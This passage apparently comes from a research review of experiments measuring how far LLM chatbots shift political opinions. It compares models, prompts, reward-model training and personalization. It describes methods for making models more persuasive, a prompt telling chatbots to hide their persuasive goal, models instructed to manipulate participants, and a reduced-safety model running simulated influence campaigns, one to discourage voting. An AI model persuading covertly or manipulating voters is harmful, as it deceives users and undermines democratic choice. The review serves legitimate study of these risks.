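On both issues, arguing for the proposal meant arguing the position more common among Democrats. All four models in the second experiment had larger average effects on that side:

| Model | Arguing the Democratic position | Arguing the Republican position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 pp | 11.8 pp |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 pp | 11.9 pp |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 pp | 9.5 pp |
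| Grok 4 | 16.9 pp | 7.9 pp |

Most of this difference comes from tuition. On tuition, the simple average over the four models was 24.6 pp for and 6.6 pp against. On the minimum wage, the averages were 16.5 pp and 13.5 pp, which are too close to tell apart given how few participants opposed the increase. On the five-point scale, the order for the minimum wage reverses, since the chatbots moved people 0.43 points when arguing for the increase and 0.64 points when arguing against it.

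One possible cause is that the models have learned to argue liberal positions better than conservative ones. Another is a difference between the participants. They heard only arguments against their existing view of in-state tuition, so those who heard the case for it had different politics from those who heard the case against it, and perhaps held their views with different strength. Conservatives who take surveys on Prolific may also be easier to persuade than other conservatives. A third possible cause is the issues, since the case for in-state tuition may contain more arguments that its opponents have not heard.

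The design cannot settle this because, as in the basic income study, participants' opinions determined which side they heard, so the two sides' arguments reached people with different views. The Democratic position was also always to agree with the survey's statement, so any general tendency to drift towards agreement would look like a Democratic advantage. A better test would recruit undecided people, assign the side at random, and cover many issues, including some where the conservative position is to support the proposal.

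The results of Velez and colleagues are evidence against a general advantage for the left, since the case against basic income had a larger effect than the case for it. The pattern reverses on another issue, so the choice of issue may be part of the explanation.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

In the August 2025 experiment, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy more than a standard advertisement of the kind campaigns already use. Some participants in the tuition group watched a 43-second video of a person arguing for the policy, which raised support by 13.5 pp. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 pp on average, and even Grok 4 raised it by 18.8 pp.

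The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker, because the advertisement failed to load. Chen and colleagues instead used a figure from their earlier experiment, where the same kind of advertisement had an effect of 9.7 percentage points. The earlier participants were less liberal, so the researchers gave more weight to those who resembled the new sample, which reduced the figure to 5.9 points. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, so their advantage over the advertisement is 7.7 points with the reweighting and 3.9 without it. The reweighted figure also has half the standard error of the original, which is odd, since reweighting usually increases it.

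Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had reached a different conclusion in the earlier paper, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They ran two experiments with about 10,400 people and older Claude models. In December 2024 they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher describing undocumented students who could not afford college. The chatbot moved people 0.36 points on a five-point index, and the video moved them 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

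A March 2025 experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second advertisements on three issues. Claude did about as well as the advertisement on tuition (20.3 against 19.1 percentage points) and the minimum wage (12.5 against 9.7), but worse on whether transgender people may use the restroom that matches their gender (6.0 against 9.8). Across all three issues, Claude and the advertisements did not differ on the yes-or-no measure, and the advertisements were slightly ahead on the five-point scale.

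It would be natural to conclude that chatbots overtook advertisements during 2025 because the models improved. The results on tuition, where both papers used the same 43-second video, only partly support that:

| Tuition experiment | March 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, yes-or-no measure | 20.3 pp | 20.3 pp |
| Advertisement, yes-or-no measure | 19.1 pp | 13.5 pp |
| Chatbot, five-point scale | 0.48 points | 0.57 points |
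| Advertisement, five-point scale | 0.51 points | 0.42 points |

On the yes-or-no measure, the chatbots did exactly as well both times, so their whole advantage in August comes from the advertisement doing worse. On the five-point scale, the advantage comes about equally from the chatbots doing better and the advertisement doing worse. The advertisement was the same video both times, so its lower score must reflect chance or a different set of participants. The August result is still a fair comparison within its own sample, but it is weak evidence of a large increase in persuasive ability between model generations.

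The instructions changed as well. The prompts in the earlier experiments drew on training materials for door-to-door canvassers and emphasised listening and compassion. The December prompt also capped each reply at 60 words. In March, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 280 words per conversation, less than half the 614 that the August chatbots wrote. Some of the improvement between the two papers could therefore come from longer replies or different instructions rather than better models.

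A chatbot also needs much more of a voter's time than an advertisement, and the voter has to agree to talk. Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper tried to put a price on this. The researchers spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat about tuition and got 55 conversations in which the person typed anything at all. With the cost of running the model, that came to $3.68 per conversation. They assumed a lasting effect of 5 pp, which makes the cost per persuaded voter

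> $3.68 / 0.05 ≈ $74

Recruiting people on Prolific instead lowered the estimated cost to $48 per person persuaded. The estimate for an ordinary video advertisement was $100, based on a price of $50 per thousand views. It used the same effect of 5 percentage points but reduced it to 1% of its size, or 0.05 points, because people pay less attention outside an experiment.

The result depends on that last reduction. The 1% was the lowest guess among the twelve experts the researchers surveyed, and the median was 14%. At the median, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers made no such reduction for the chatbot, although they acknowledge that people on Prolific engaged with it more than people who came through Meta. The estimate of $48 to $74 therefore doesn't establish that chatbots are cheaper. They would also be hard to scale up,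 because Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, and an effect of 5 pp would yield only 5,500 votes.

### Evidence on newer models

Claude models also tend to be the most persuasive in later experiments, though each experiment has a limitation. The basic income pilot by Velez and colleagues tested two models, and Claude Sonnet 5 had a larger effect (0.82 SD) than DeepSeek V3.2 (0.56 SD). The difference of about 0.26 SD has a standard error of at most about 0.14, so Claude was probably more persuasive, but the evidence is not conclusive. Part of the difference may also come from how reliably each model followed its instructions. In a separate check with simulated conversations, Claude argued its assigned side in 53 of 60 cases and DeepSeek in 45.

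*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest set of newer models. It is a version of the study with 18,978 conversations described earlier. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 to argue about British policies. They describe Claude Opus 4.6 as the most persuasive model throughout and chose it for a later experiment on charitable donations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, ranks the two Claude models as the most persuasive, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, but this ranking agrees with the researchers' description of Opus 4.6.

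All six models in the attitude experiments used the information prompt. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, that prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average effect and almost halved GPT-5's. If the newer models respond in the same way, a comparison based only on this prompt favours Claude. The model that persuades best with this prompt may not be the one that persuades best when each model has the instructions that suit it.

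Google has also run studies with people, but the results do not rank Gemini against its rivals. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants who talked with a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them had 2.1 times the odds of reversing their view on a public policy, compared with a group that used no AI. If 10 in 100 people would have reversed their view without AI, this means about 19 would do so after talking with the model. The odds ratio was 3.4 for finance and 1.4 for health, so the effect of the same approach can vary widely by subject. Google DeepMind (2026) says these evaluations are the basis for its tests of harmful manipulation in models including Gemini 3 Pro.

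Companies also publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and in related documents. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework, covering models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and the automation of AI research.

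In an update on its election safeguards, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately in 94% of simulated attempts to run an influence operation, such as a campaign with fake personas, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 90%. These figures measure how often the models decline to help, not how many people they would persuade if they did help. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a third-party summary, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of the model's ability to run such operations. A version with reduced safety training ran campaigns, including one to discourage voting, on a simulated social network. This is closer to a test of persuasive power, but it still doesn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

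Model families also differ in which positions they will argue for. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that newer GPT and Claude models almost never try to persuade people of extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro still does. A less persuasive model that complies could be more useful to an operator with a harmful aim than a more persuasive one that refuses. This difference hardly matters on ordinary policy questions, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested almost always complied.

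None of these experiments on people includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. The newest models they cover are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.20, and no single experiment compared all four.

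## Model size, training for persuasion and personalization

Comparing Claude with Grok shows that one persuades better but not why, because neither Anthropic nor xAI publishes how it trains its models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained many of their models themselves, so they could separate the effect of a model's size from that of its post-training. They also tested whether models persuade better when they know something about the person they are talking to. Size affected how persuasive a model was, post-training could have a larger effect, and personal information made little difference.

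If model size determined how persuasive a chatbot is, only the few companies that can afford the largest models could run the most persuasive ones. If post-training can make up for size, a small group with a free model could compete with those companies.

The study's three experiments covered 707 British political issues and 19 models, the newest from spring 2025. Its count of 76,977 participants comes from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

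### How the study isolated size

The researchers measured size by the computing power that went into a model's first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. For the open models, their figures follow a common rule of thumb:

> computing power ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, took about one five-thousandth as many.

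Large chatbots have usually had more careful post-training than small ones, so comparing them directly would be misleading. The researchers instead took ten open models that had not yet been trained as chatbots and gave them all the same post-training, on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. They removed conversations in which a chatbot refused a request, so that the models would be more likely to argue as instructed. Any remaining differences in persuasiveness must then come from the first stage of training.

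The table lists some of these models, then models that companies post-trained themselves. Effects are in percentage points (pp) on the 0–100 scale.

| Model | Post-trained by | Computing power (smallest = 1) | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | Researchers | 1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Researchers | 23 | 5.4 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | Researchers | 180 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Researchers | 875 | 8.0 |
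| Llama 3.1 405B | Researchers | about 5,000 | 8.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B-chat | Alibaba | 180 | 8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | about 360 (estimate) | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | OpenAI | about 5,300 (estimate) | 8.6 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | OpenAI | about 5,300 (estimate) | 11.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | about 29,000 (estimate) | 10.5 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | about 64,000 (estimate) | 9.1 |

The researchers then fitted a straight line to the effects:

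> persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(computing power)

The coefficient b is the gain in persuasion from each tenfold increase in computing power. Across all the models, b was 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13), so doubling the computing power adds about half a point. Among the ten models with identical post-training, b was 1.83 pp, so better post-training of larger models does not explain the trend.

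A straight line may overestimate how persuasive the largest models are. The 23-fold increase from the smallest model to Qwen1.5-7B added 4.2 points, but a further 217-fold increase to Llama 3.1 405B added only 3.3. A flexible curve fitted the ten models slightly better than a straight line, but the difference was not reliable. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers also found diminishing returns to size when people read a single message instead of having a conversation.

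### Two versions of GPT-4o

The strongest case for post-training comes from two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers believe that the two are the same size and differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version was 3.50 pp more persuasive. On the fitted line, a gain that large would take

> 10^(3.50 / 1.59) ≈ 160 times more computing power

This multiple is very uncertain, because small changes in the slope alter it a lot. Across the slope's interval, it ranges from about 40 to 1,900. The 3.50 points also include conversations where a separate model helped choose the replies. Without those, the gap is 3.15 points, which corresponds to roughly 100 times more computing power. All of these figures come from extending the line well beyond the largest model tested. If returns to size are shrinking, even more computing power would be needed.

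The comparison also assumes that the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in post-training. Outsiders cannot verify this, because OpenAI does not publish the model's size or what it changed between the versions.

The two versions of Qwen1.5-72B avoid this problem because they have the same publicly known size. Alibaba's own post-trained version had an effect of 8.7 pp, compared with 6.3 pp for the version that the researchers post-trained on ordinary conversations. The 2.4-point gap is about three times its standard error and corresponds to the gain from roughly 33 times more computing power. Alibaba was presumably not trying to make its model politically persuasive, so ordinary commercial post-training can apparently increase persuasiveness as a side effect.

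### Why size predicts little among commercial models

Among models that companies had post-trained, a tenfold increase in computing power came with a gain in persuasiveness of only 0.32 percentage points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are thought to be several times larger than GPT-4o, yet the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either.

Size may still matter in the best models. Each company uses its own post-training, so a large model with unsuitable post-training can score below a smaller one and hide any benefit of size. The data are also weaker, because these models span a range of about 360 to 1 in computing power, compared with 5,000 to 1 for the ten open models, and most of their sizes are outside estimates. The study's supplement contains two estimates for GPT-4o that differ by a factor of four.

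The slope was lower for the commercial models than for the open ones, and the difference is probably not just chance. Size is a poor guide to persuasiveness when choosing between commercial models.

Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in Chen and colleagues' second experiment, despite its high score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They cite xAI's report that it answered 50.7% of the questions, about twice the score of OpenAI's o3 a few months earlier. They still conclude that gains in general ability are making models more persuasive, but the experiments cannot show whether ability or post-training was responsible because they did not vary the two separately.

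### Two ways to train a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade, using conversations from their first experiment as examples.

In the simpler method, the researchers trained models to imitate the replies in the most persuasive conversations. To select these, they dropped the conversations with the weakest models and predicted each remaining participant's final opinion from their starting opinion, background and issue. They then kept the quarter of conversations in which people had moved furthest beyond the prediction.

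The other method used a reward model, a separate model that scored the chatbot's draft replies. To build it, the researchers trained GPT-4o on conversations cut off at different points to predict how far the participant's opinion would eventually move. It also learned to predict the participant's next message and rating of the conversation, which helped stop it from memorising its training examples.

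The reward model chose among 12 drafts at each turn (20 in the last experiment), and the chatbot's own weights did not change. In an idealised case where the quality of drafts follows a bell curve, the average gain per reply is

> gain ≈ r × s × m

Here r is the correlation between the scores and the drafts' real persuasiveness, s is how much the drafts differ in persuasiveness, and m is how far the best draft typically stands above the average, in standard deviations. For 12 drafts, m is about 1.6, and for 20 it is about 1.9, so extra drafts add little. If all the drafts are equally persuasive, even a perfect scorer can't improve the result.

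The researchers tried every combination of the two methods on a small and a large open model:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 5.9 pp | 7.6 pp |
| Imitation | 6.7 pp | 7.8 pp |
| Reward model | 9.0 pp | 9.8 pp |
| Both | 9.1 pp | 9.9 pp |

On average, the reward model added 2.32 pp, while imitation added 0.26 pp, which could be due to chance. The study's headline figure, an increase in persuasiveness of up to 51% from post-training, corresponds to the small model's rise from 5.93 to 8.97 pp with the reward model alone.

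Imitation may have done badly because one person's change of opinion is a noisy sign of a good argument. Some people in the top quarter were probably just easy to persuade or answered carelessly the first time. The reward model was trained on about six times as many conversations, including unsuccessful ones, so it could learn to tell good replies from bad ones.

The reward model helped commercial models much less, adding 0.63 pp on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less (a small s in the formula), which would make choosing between them less useful.

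### How a small model matched a large one

With the reward model, Llama 3.1 8B had an effect of 9.0 percentage points, slightly above the 8.6 points of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in the same experiment. The first stage of GPT-4o's training used an estimated 50 times more computing power than Llama's. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025), in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, present this as evidence that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to persuade as well as huge commercial ones.

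That overstates what the small model did alone. The only fine-tuning of its weights was imitation training, which by itself brought it to just 6.7 pp. The rest of the gain came from using a reward model to choose among 12 drafts at every turn. That reward model was built from GPT-4o and run through OpenAI's service, so the small model needed GPT-4o's help to match it. Someone trying to avoid commercial safeguards would need an open reward model that works as well, and tens of thousands of conversations with real people to train it.

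A state or a well-funded campaign could meet both requirements. The method could also improve, because the reward model selected only among replies written under the same strategy, and selecting across strategies would give it more variety. But the level of persuasion it would need to match has also risen. By March 2025, GPT-4o reached 11.8 pp with no persuasion training by the researchers.

### Later experiments on persuasion training

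A 2026 experiment reached nearly the opposite result about the two kinds of training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts on ten issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. They trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B in three stages:

1. They trained it on web pages about conspiracy theories, mainly because it otherwise refused to write persuasively.
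2. They trained it to imitate persuasive arguments.
3. They showed it pairs of arguments for the same claim and adjusted it towards the one that had persuaded people more.

Imitation raised the average change in opinion from 0.10 to 0.18 points on the study's agreement scale, a difference of 0.30 standard deviations. Training on pairs added only 0.03 standard deviations.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Imitation training here started from a model trained on conspiracy websites, which was easier to improve than the working chatbot used in the 2025 study. The pairs came from the same collection of arguments as the imitation stage, so they added little new information. Training on the pairs also changed the model's weights in advance, while the reward model judged each reply during the conversation. With about 175 people per group, the experiment could have missed a gain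 from the pairs that was three-quarters as large as the gain from imitation.

The experiment may also not have been very sensitive to changes in opinion. The researchers asked GPT-4 to write persuasive texts, but these shifted opinions no more than neutral texts did. Most other research finds that models of that generation can shift opinions, so the texts or the measure may have been unusually weak.

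*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) describes using reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 3 billion parameters, by rewarding it when it persuaded another language model. The model became more persuasive, including with listener models it had not trained with, but remained less persuasive than the leading models. No people took part, so this is weak evidence about persuading voters.

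### What personal information adds

Political microtargeting uses data about individuals to choose the message each one receives. It became notorious after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to have used it in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. A language model could in principle go much further and write a new argument for every voter.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalization by randomly choosing which models received information about the participant. In the simplest version, the prompt included the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. In other versions, they used personal information when training the chatbot or the reward model, adding details such as age, education, party and trust in AI.

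On average, personalization raised the effect by 0.43 pp (interval 0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the 8.5 pp effect without it. On the fitted line, less than a doubling of computing power gives the same gain. The average combines 11 estimates, which ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 pp. The average gain was 0.67 pp where the reward model was in use and 0.36 pp elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

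Personalization can only help if different arguments suit different people. Suppose half of voters would move 10 points after hearing about costs and 6 after hearing about fairness, while the other half would do the reverse. Giving everyone the same argument would move them 8 points on average, and perfect targeting would move them 10. If the cost argument worked better on everyone, targeting would add nothing. The researchers take the small effect of personalization as evidence that people mostly respond to the same arguments.

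Another explanation is that participants tell the chatbot what they think as they go, so even a chatbot that starts with no information can personalize its replies after a message or two. The 0.43 points measure only the value of having the information in advance. Having that information could matter more for a leaflet or an advertisement, where the sender gets no reply to learn from.

### Studies that found larger effects

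The best-known contrary result comes from Salvi and others (2025), who had 900 people debate with GPT-4 or with a human. Dalmiere and colleagues report that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading people than humans without that information. If those humans had a 50% chance of persuading someone, GPT-4 would have a 64.4% chance.

This figure compares an AI that has personal information with a human who doesn't, so it doesn't measure the effect of personalization alone. Isolating that effect requires comparing the same model with and without the information, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

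In four studies with 1,788 people, Matz and others (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to the reader's psychological profile were more influential than generic ones. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), the topics included consumer marketing and health as well as politics. Personalization may help less in politics, since people may differ more in what makes a phone appealing than in which facts about taxes they find convincing. The studies also tested written messages from models that are now several generations old.

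The evidence on politics alone is mixed. Simchon and others argued that AI makes microtargeting more powerful, while Hackenburg and Margetts, in an earlier experiment with messages from GPT-4, found little benefit. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the same split, in which some studies found gains and other large ones found little improvement over a strong generic prompt. For political conversations, the 2025 estimate deserves the most weight because it comes from tens of thousands of conversations in which only the personal information differed.

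This result may not hold for chatbots that know much more about their users. The participants in 2025 supplied a few survey answers and a short explanation. Some assistants now remember earlier conversations or draw on data from other apps, which could reveal a person's worries and habits in far more detail. *Tailored to you* compares memory-based and survey-based personalization, but for personal advice, not political persuasion.

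### Combining the methods, and newer models

A campaign could combine these methods. To estimate how persuasive they could be together, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of language model, prompt, training and personalization would work best. They did not use any conversation to produce its own prediction. In the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, the average effect was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp across all conditions. Among people who disagreed at the start, it was 26.1 pp, compared with 15.2 pp.

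Newer models have come close to that figure without special training. The 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found an average effect of 13.9 pp in its two main experiments, compared with 10.6 pp for the same kind of information prompt in 2025. On the fitted line, this increase would take more than 100 times the computing power, so larger models alone are unlikely to explain it.

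Better post-training may explain part of the increase, but the experiments also differed. The newer one used only ten policy positions, which champion debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Its conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, compared with an average of nine in 2025. The newer experiment also did not vary size or post-training separately, so the 2025 estimates are still the best available for how much each contributes, although all the models they are based on are now out of date.

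## Telling the model to persuade, and by which strategy

The most important instruction in a persuasion prompt is to argue for a side. Without it, conversations about the same issues change opinions much less, and sometimes not at all. Advice on how to argue matters less. The advice with the best record is to rely on facts and evidence. This made models more persuasive on average in the large British study, but it made two of OpenAI's newer models less persuasive in an American study.

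### With and without an instruction to argue

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with and without this instruction. Its 1,523 American participants considered a policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, software assigned them to a three-minute chat or no chat, and then they chose to support or oppose the proposal.

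The researchers asked 43 models policy questions from a national survey, telling each to answer as an American voter. For each topic, they then chose models that gave the most conservative or the most liberal answers. On gun control, for example, Grok 4.3 was one of the conservative models and GPT-4o one of the liberal ones. In some chats, the system prompt told the model to argue its side of the proposal, and in others it told the same model only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

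Models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 percentage points on the support-or-oppose question). Instructing models to argue added 10.6 points. With that instruction, participants ended on the model's side in 60% of conversations, compared with 50% when models behaved naturally, which is about the rate expected if talking to the model had no effect.

The researchers found no effect in natural conversations, and the confidence interval rules out the smallest effect they had decided, before collecting the data, would be meaningful. They stopped recruiting early because more participants had almost no chance of changing this result.

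The study's overall effect of 3.5 pp is an average over conversations in which the chatbot was told to persuade, where the effect was about 10 pp, and natural conversations, where it was near zero. The researchers deliberately assigned about twice as many people to the natural conversations, where a small effect would be hardest to detect. A different split would have changed the average, so 3.5 pp measures neither the effect of ordinary use nor that of a chatbot told to persuade.

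Another group discussed the proposals with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had instructions to present both sides. Their answers were much like those of people who had no chat, so a few minutes with an AI did not shift opinion by itself. The chatbots moved people less when they argued against the person's own party. The researchers want to see this result replicated before relying on it, because they had predicted no difference and other studies found larger effects among people who disagreed at the start.

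An experiment with spoken conversations did find an effect without instructing the model to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded a short statement of their own views. In two of the groups, the system prompt gave the model a position to maintain if it was tenable, but did not tell it to persuade anyone.

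| Instruction to GPT-4o | Shift compared with the control group | Shift compared with no position |
|---|---|---|
| No position | −0.37 | – |
| Maintain that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| Maintain that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 | +0.75 |

The last column subtracts the shift that GPT-4o produced without a position. By that measure, the instruction made a similar difference in both directions. Each of the two figures has a standard error of about 0.2, so they are too close to tell apart. The model seems much better at arguing the feminist side when compared with the control group because its default behaviour already moved people towards "not far enough".

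Frantzi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o argues less well for a position that conflicts with its own leaning, and their analysis of the transcripts gives this some support. GPT-4o hedged in 89% of conversations when it argued that feminism had gone too far. It addressed the participant's stated reasons in only 52% of those conversations, compared with 85% when it argued the other side. The researchers acknowledge that good arguments that feminism has gone too far may also be scarcer. The instruction to argue that position still moved people about as far from the default as the opposite instruction did.

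The two experiments had different results on whether a chatbot changes people's views when nobody has told it what to argue. One possible reason is that ten minutes of speech gives a model's leaning more time to show than three minutes of typing. An 11-point scale can also detect small shifts that a choice between support and oppose would miss, and GPT-4o may have a stronger leaning on feminism than the models in the American study had on taxes or policing. In both experiments, telling the model which side to take had a larger effect than any leaning it already had.

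### Eight ways to argue

A prompt can also tell the model how to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight prompts, most based on research into political persuasion, and randomly assigned one to each conversation.

| Prompt | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of good facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing |
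| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to moral values the person already holds |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from debates in the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Choose freely from all the strategies above, or use none |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no advice on how |

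The information prompt had the largest effect, 10.60 pp on the 0–100 scale, which is 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34 pp. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.37 pp. The "mega" prompt, which let the model choose among all the strategies, worked less well than telling it to use information.

Prompts telling the models to use moral reframing or deep canvassing had significantly smaller effects than the basic prompt, although both techniques have a record of success among human campaigners. They may not suit a chatbot in a conversation of about seven turns.

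Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had also found that messages customised to the reader, as theory recommends, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

In the British study, the information prompt produced a large gain compared with the other methods. Based on the researchers' fitted trend for model size, achieving the same gain with a larger model would take about 28 times more computing power. The gain also matches what the reward model added to the open models, although the prompt is only a few sentences long.

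The information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than the August 2024 version. But it made all three more persuasive, so the sensible conclusion in 2025 was that an operator should tell any capable model to use facts.

### The information prompt on newer models

Chen and colleagues tested that conclusion in both of their experiments by giving half of the chatbots the same information prompt and the other half a plain prompt. Averaged over the models, there was no clear difference. In the first experiment, the information prompt had an effect of 13.9 pp on the minimum wage and 19.6 pp on tuition, compared with 13.3 and 21.0 pp for the plain prompt. The averages hide opposite results for different models:

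| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 pp | 19.2 pp | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 pp | 18.2 pp | +1.8 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 pp | 15.6 pp | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 pp | 12.7 pp | −4.4 |
| *November 2025* | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp | +2.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp | +3.3 |
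| GPT-5 | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp | −9.4 |

The drop in the GPT models' persuasiveness is the best-supported result here. In the August experiment, each change has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so GPT-4.1's drop is unlikely to be chance, while the other three changes easily could be. For November, the individual debates are more informative than the combined figures, whose standard errors mostly reflect differences between the debates. GPT-5's effect fell from 18.1 pp with the plain prompt to 9.9 pp with the information prompt when it argued against a higher minimum wage, and from 28.4 to 6.4 pp when it argued for one. The 6.4 pp effect is not clearly different from zero.

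Claude's gain is also more than noise in at least one debate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 argued against a higher minimum wage, its effect rose from 12.7 to 18.8 pp, an increase of nearly three times its standard error. Grok 4 gained in both minimum-wage debates, though neither gain is large enough to rule out chance. The information prompt reduced Gemini 3's effect on the yes-or-no measure but raised it from 0.48 to 0.54 points on the five-point scale.

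These differences are large enough to change which model looks best. GPT-5 with the plain prompt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the information prompt were nearly tied, at 20.4 and 20.3 pp. The 9.4-point gap between GPT-5's two prompts is also wider than the 6.9-point gap between Claude and Grok, the most and least persuasive of the four models when results are averaged across the two prompts. An operator could therefore lose more persuasive effect by giving GPT-5 the wrong prompt than by choosing Grok over Claude.

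GPT-5 followed the information prompt closely but, unlike Claude, did not become more persuasive. A later rating of the conversations scored the use of named sources and figures from 1 to 5. GPT-5's average rose from 1.8 with the plain prompt to 4.8 with the information prompt, and Claude's rose from 2.3 to 4.6.

Differences between developers don't explain the pattern either. The same information prompt made OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive in Britain but made its GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 less persuasive in the United States.

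### Comparing the two prompts line by line

The two prompts that Chen and colleagues used differ in almost every line, not only in strategy, length and disclosure:

| Part of the prompt | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Persuade the user to support or oppose the policy | The same, as the "primary goal" of the conversation |
| Disclosure | No instruction | Do not tell the user that the goal is to persuade |
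| Role | None | A canvasser who specialises in persuading with information |
| Opening | No instruction | Say hello, then start persuading |
| Length | Be concise, and do not try to say everything in one response | No limit |
| Format | Plain text without formatting | No instruction |
| Staying on topic | Keep responses focused and relevant | Respond flexibly to what the user says |
| Method | None | Lead with strong evidence, offer new facts, cite studies, use analogies, correct misconceptions, prefer logic to emotion |

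Only the last row is clearly about strategy, but it contains several instructions. Analogies and corrections could help or hurt regardless of how many facts a reply contains. The ban on emotional appeals could also matter, because it removes an option that the plain prompt allows.

GPT-5 may have done poorly because its replies were too long. The information prompt omits the request for concise replies and the ban on formatting, and if GPT-5 responded with long lists of findings, participants may have skimmed them. A model that is brief by default would lose less without these limits, which could explain why the same change in wording helped one model and harmed another. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

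Concealing the intent to persuade may matter too. The plain prompt allowed a chatbot to say it was trying to persuade, which might have made some participants more resistant and others more trusting. The experiment cannot separate the effect of concealment from the effect of the facts.

Chen and colleagues' plain prompt also differs from the basic prompt in the British study because it asks for concise, focused replies. If those requests make a chatbot more persuasive, the information prompt was compared with a stronger baseline in the American experiments. This could explain a smaller average gain, but not why Claude improved while GPT-5 got much worse, unless the two models respond differently to those requests.

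The studies may also disagree because the British one used hundreds of political issues and the American one used two. A cleaner test would keep the whole plain prompt and add one sentence asking for facts and evidence. Other versions could add only the ban on disclosure or remove only the length limit. Until someone runs this test on current models, the American results support only the conclusion that this particular information prompt, taken as a whole, suits some models and not others.

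### Elections in three countries

Another way to learn what facts contribute is to tell the chatbot not to use them. Lin and colleagues did this in experiments around national elections, where the chatbots argued for candidates instead of policies.

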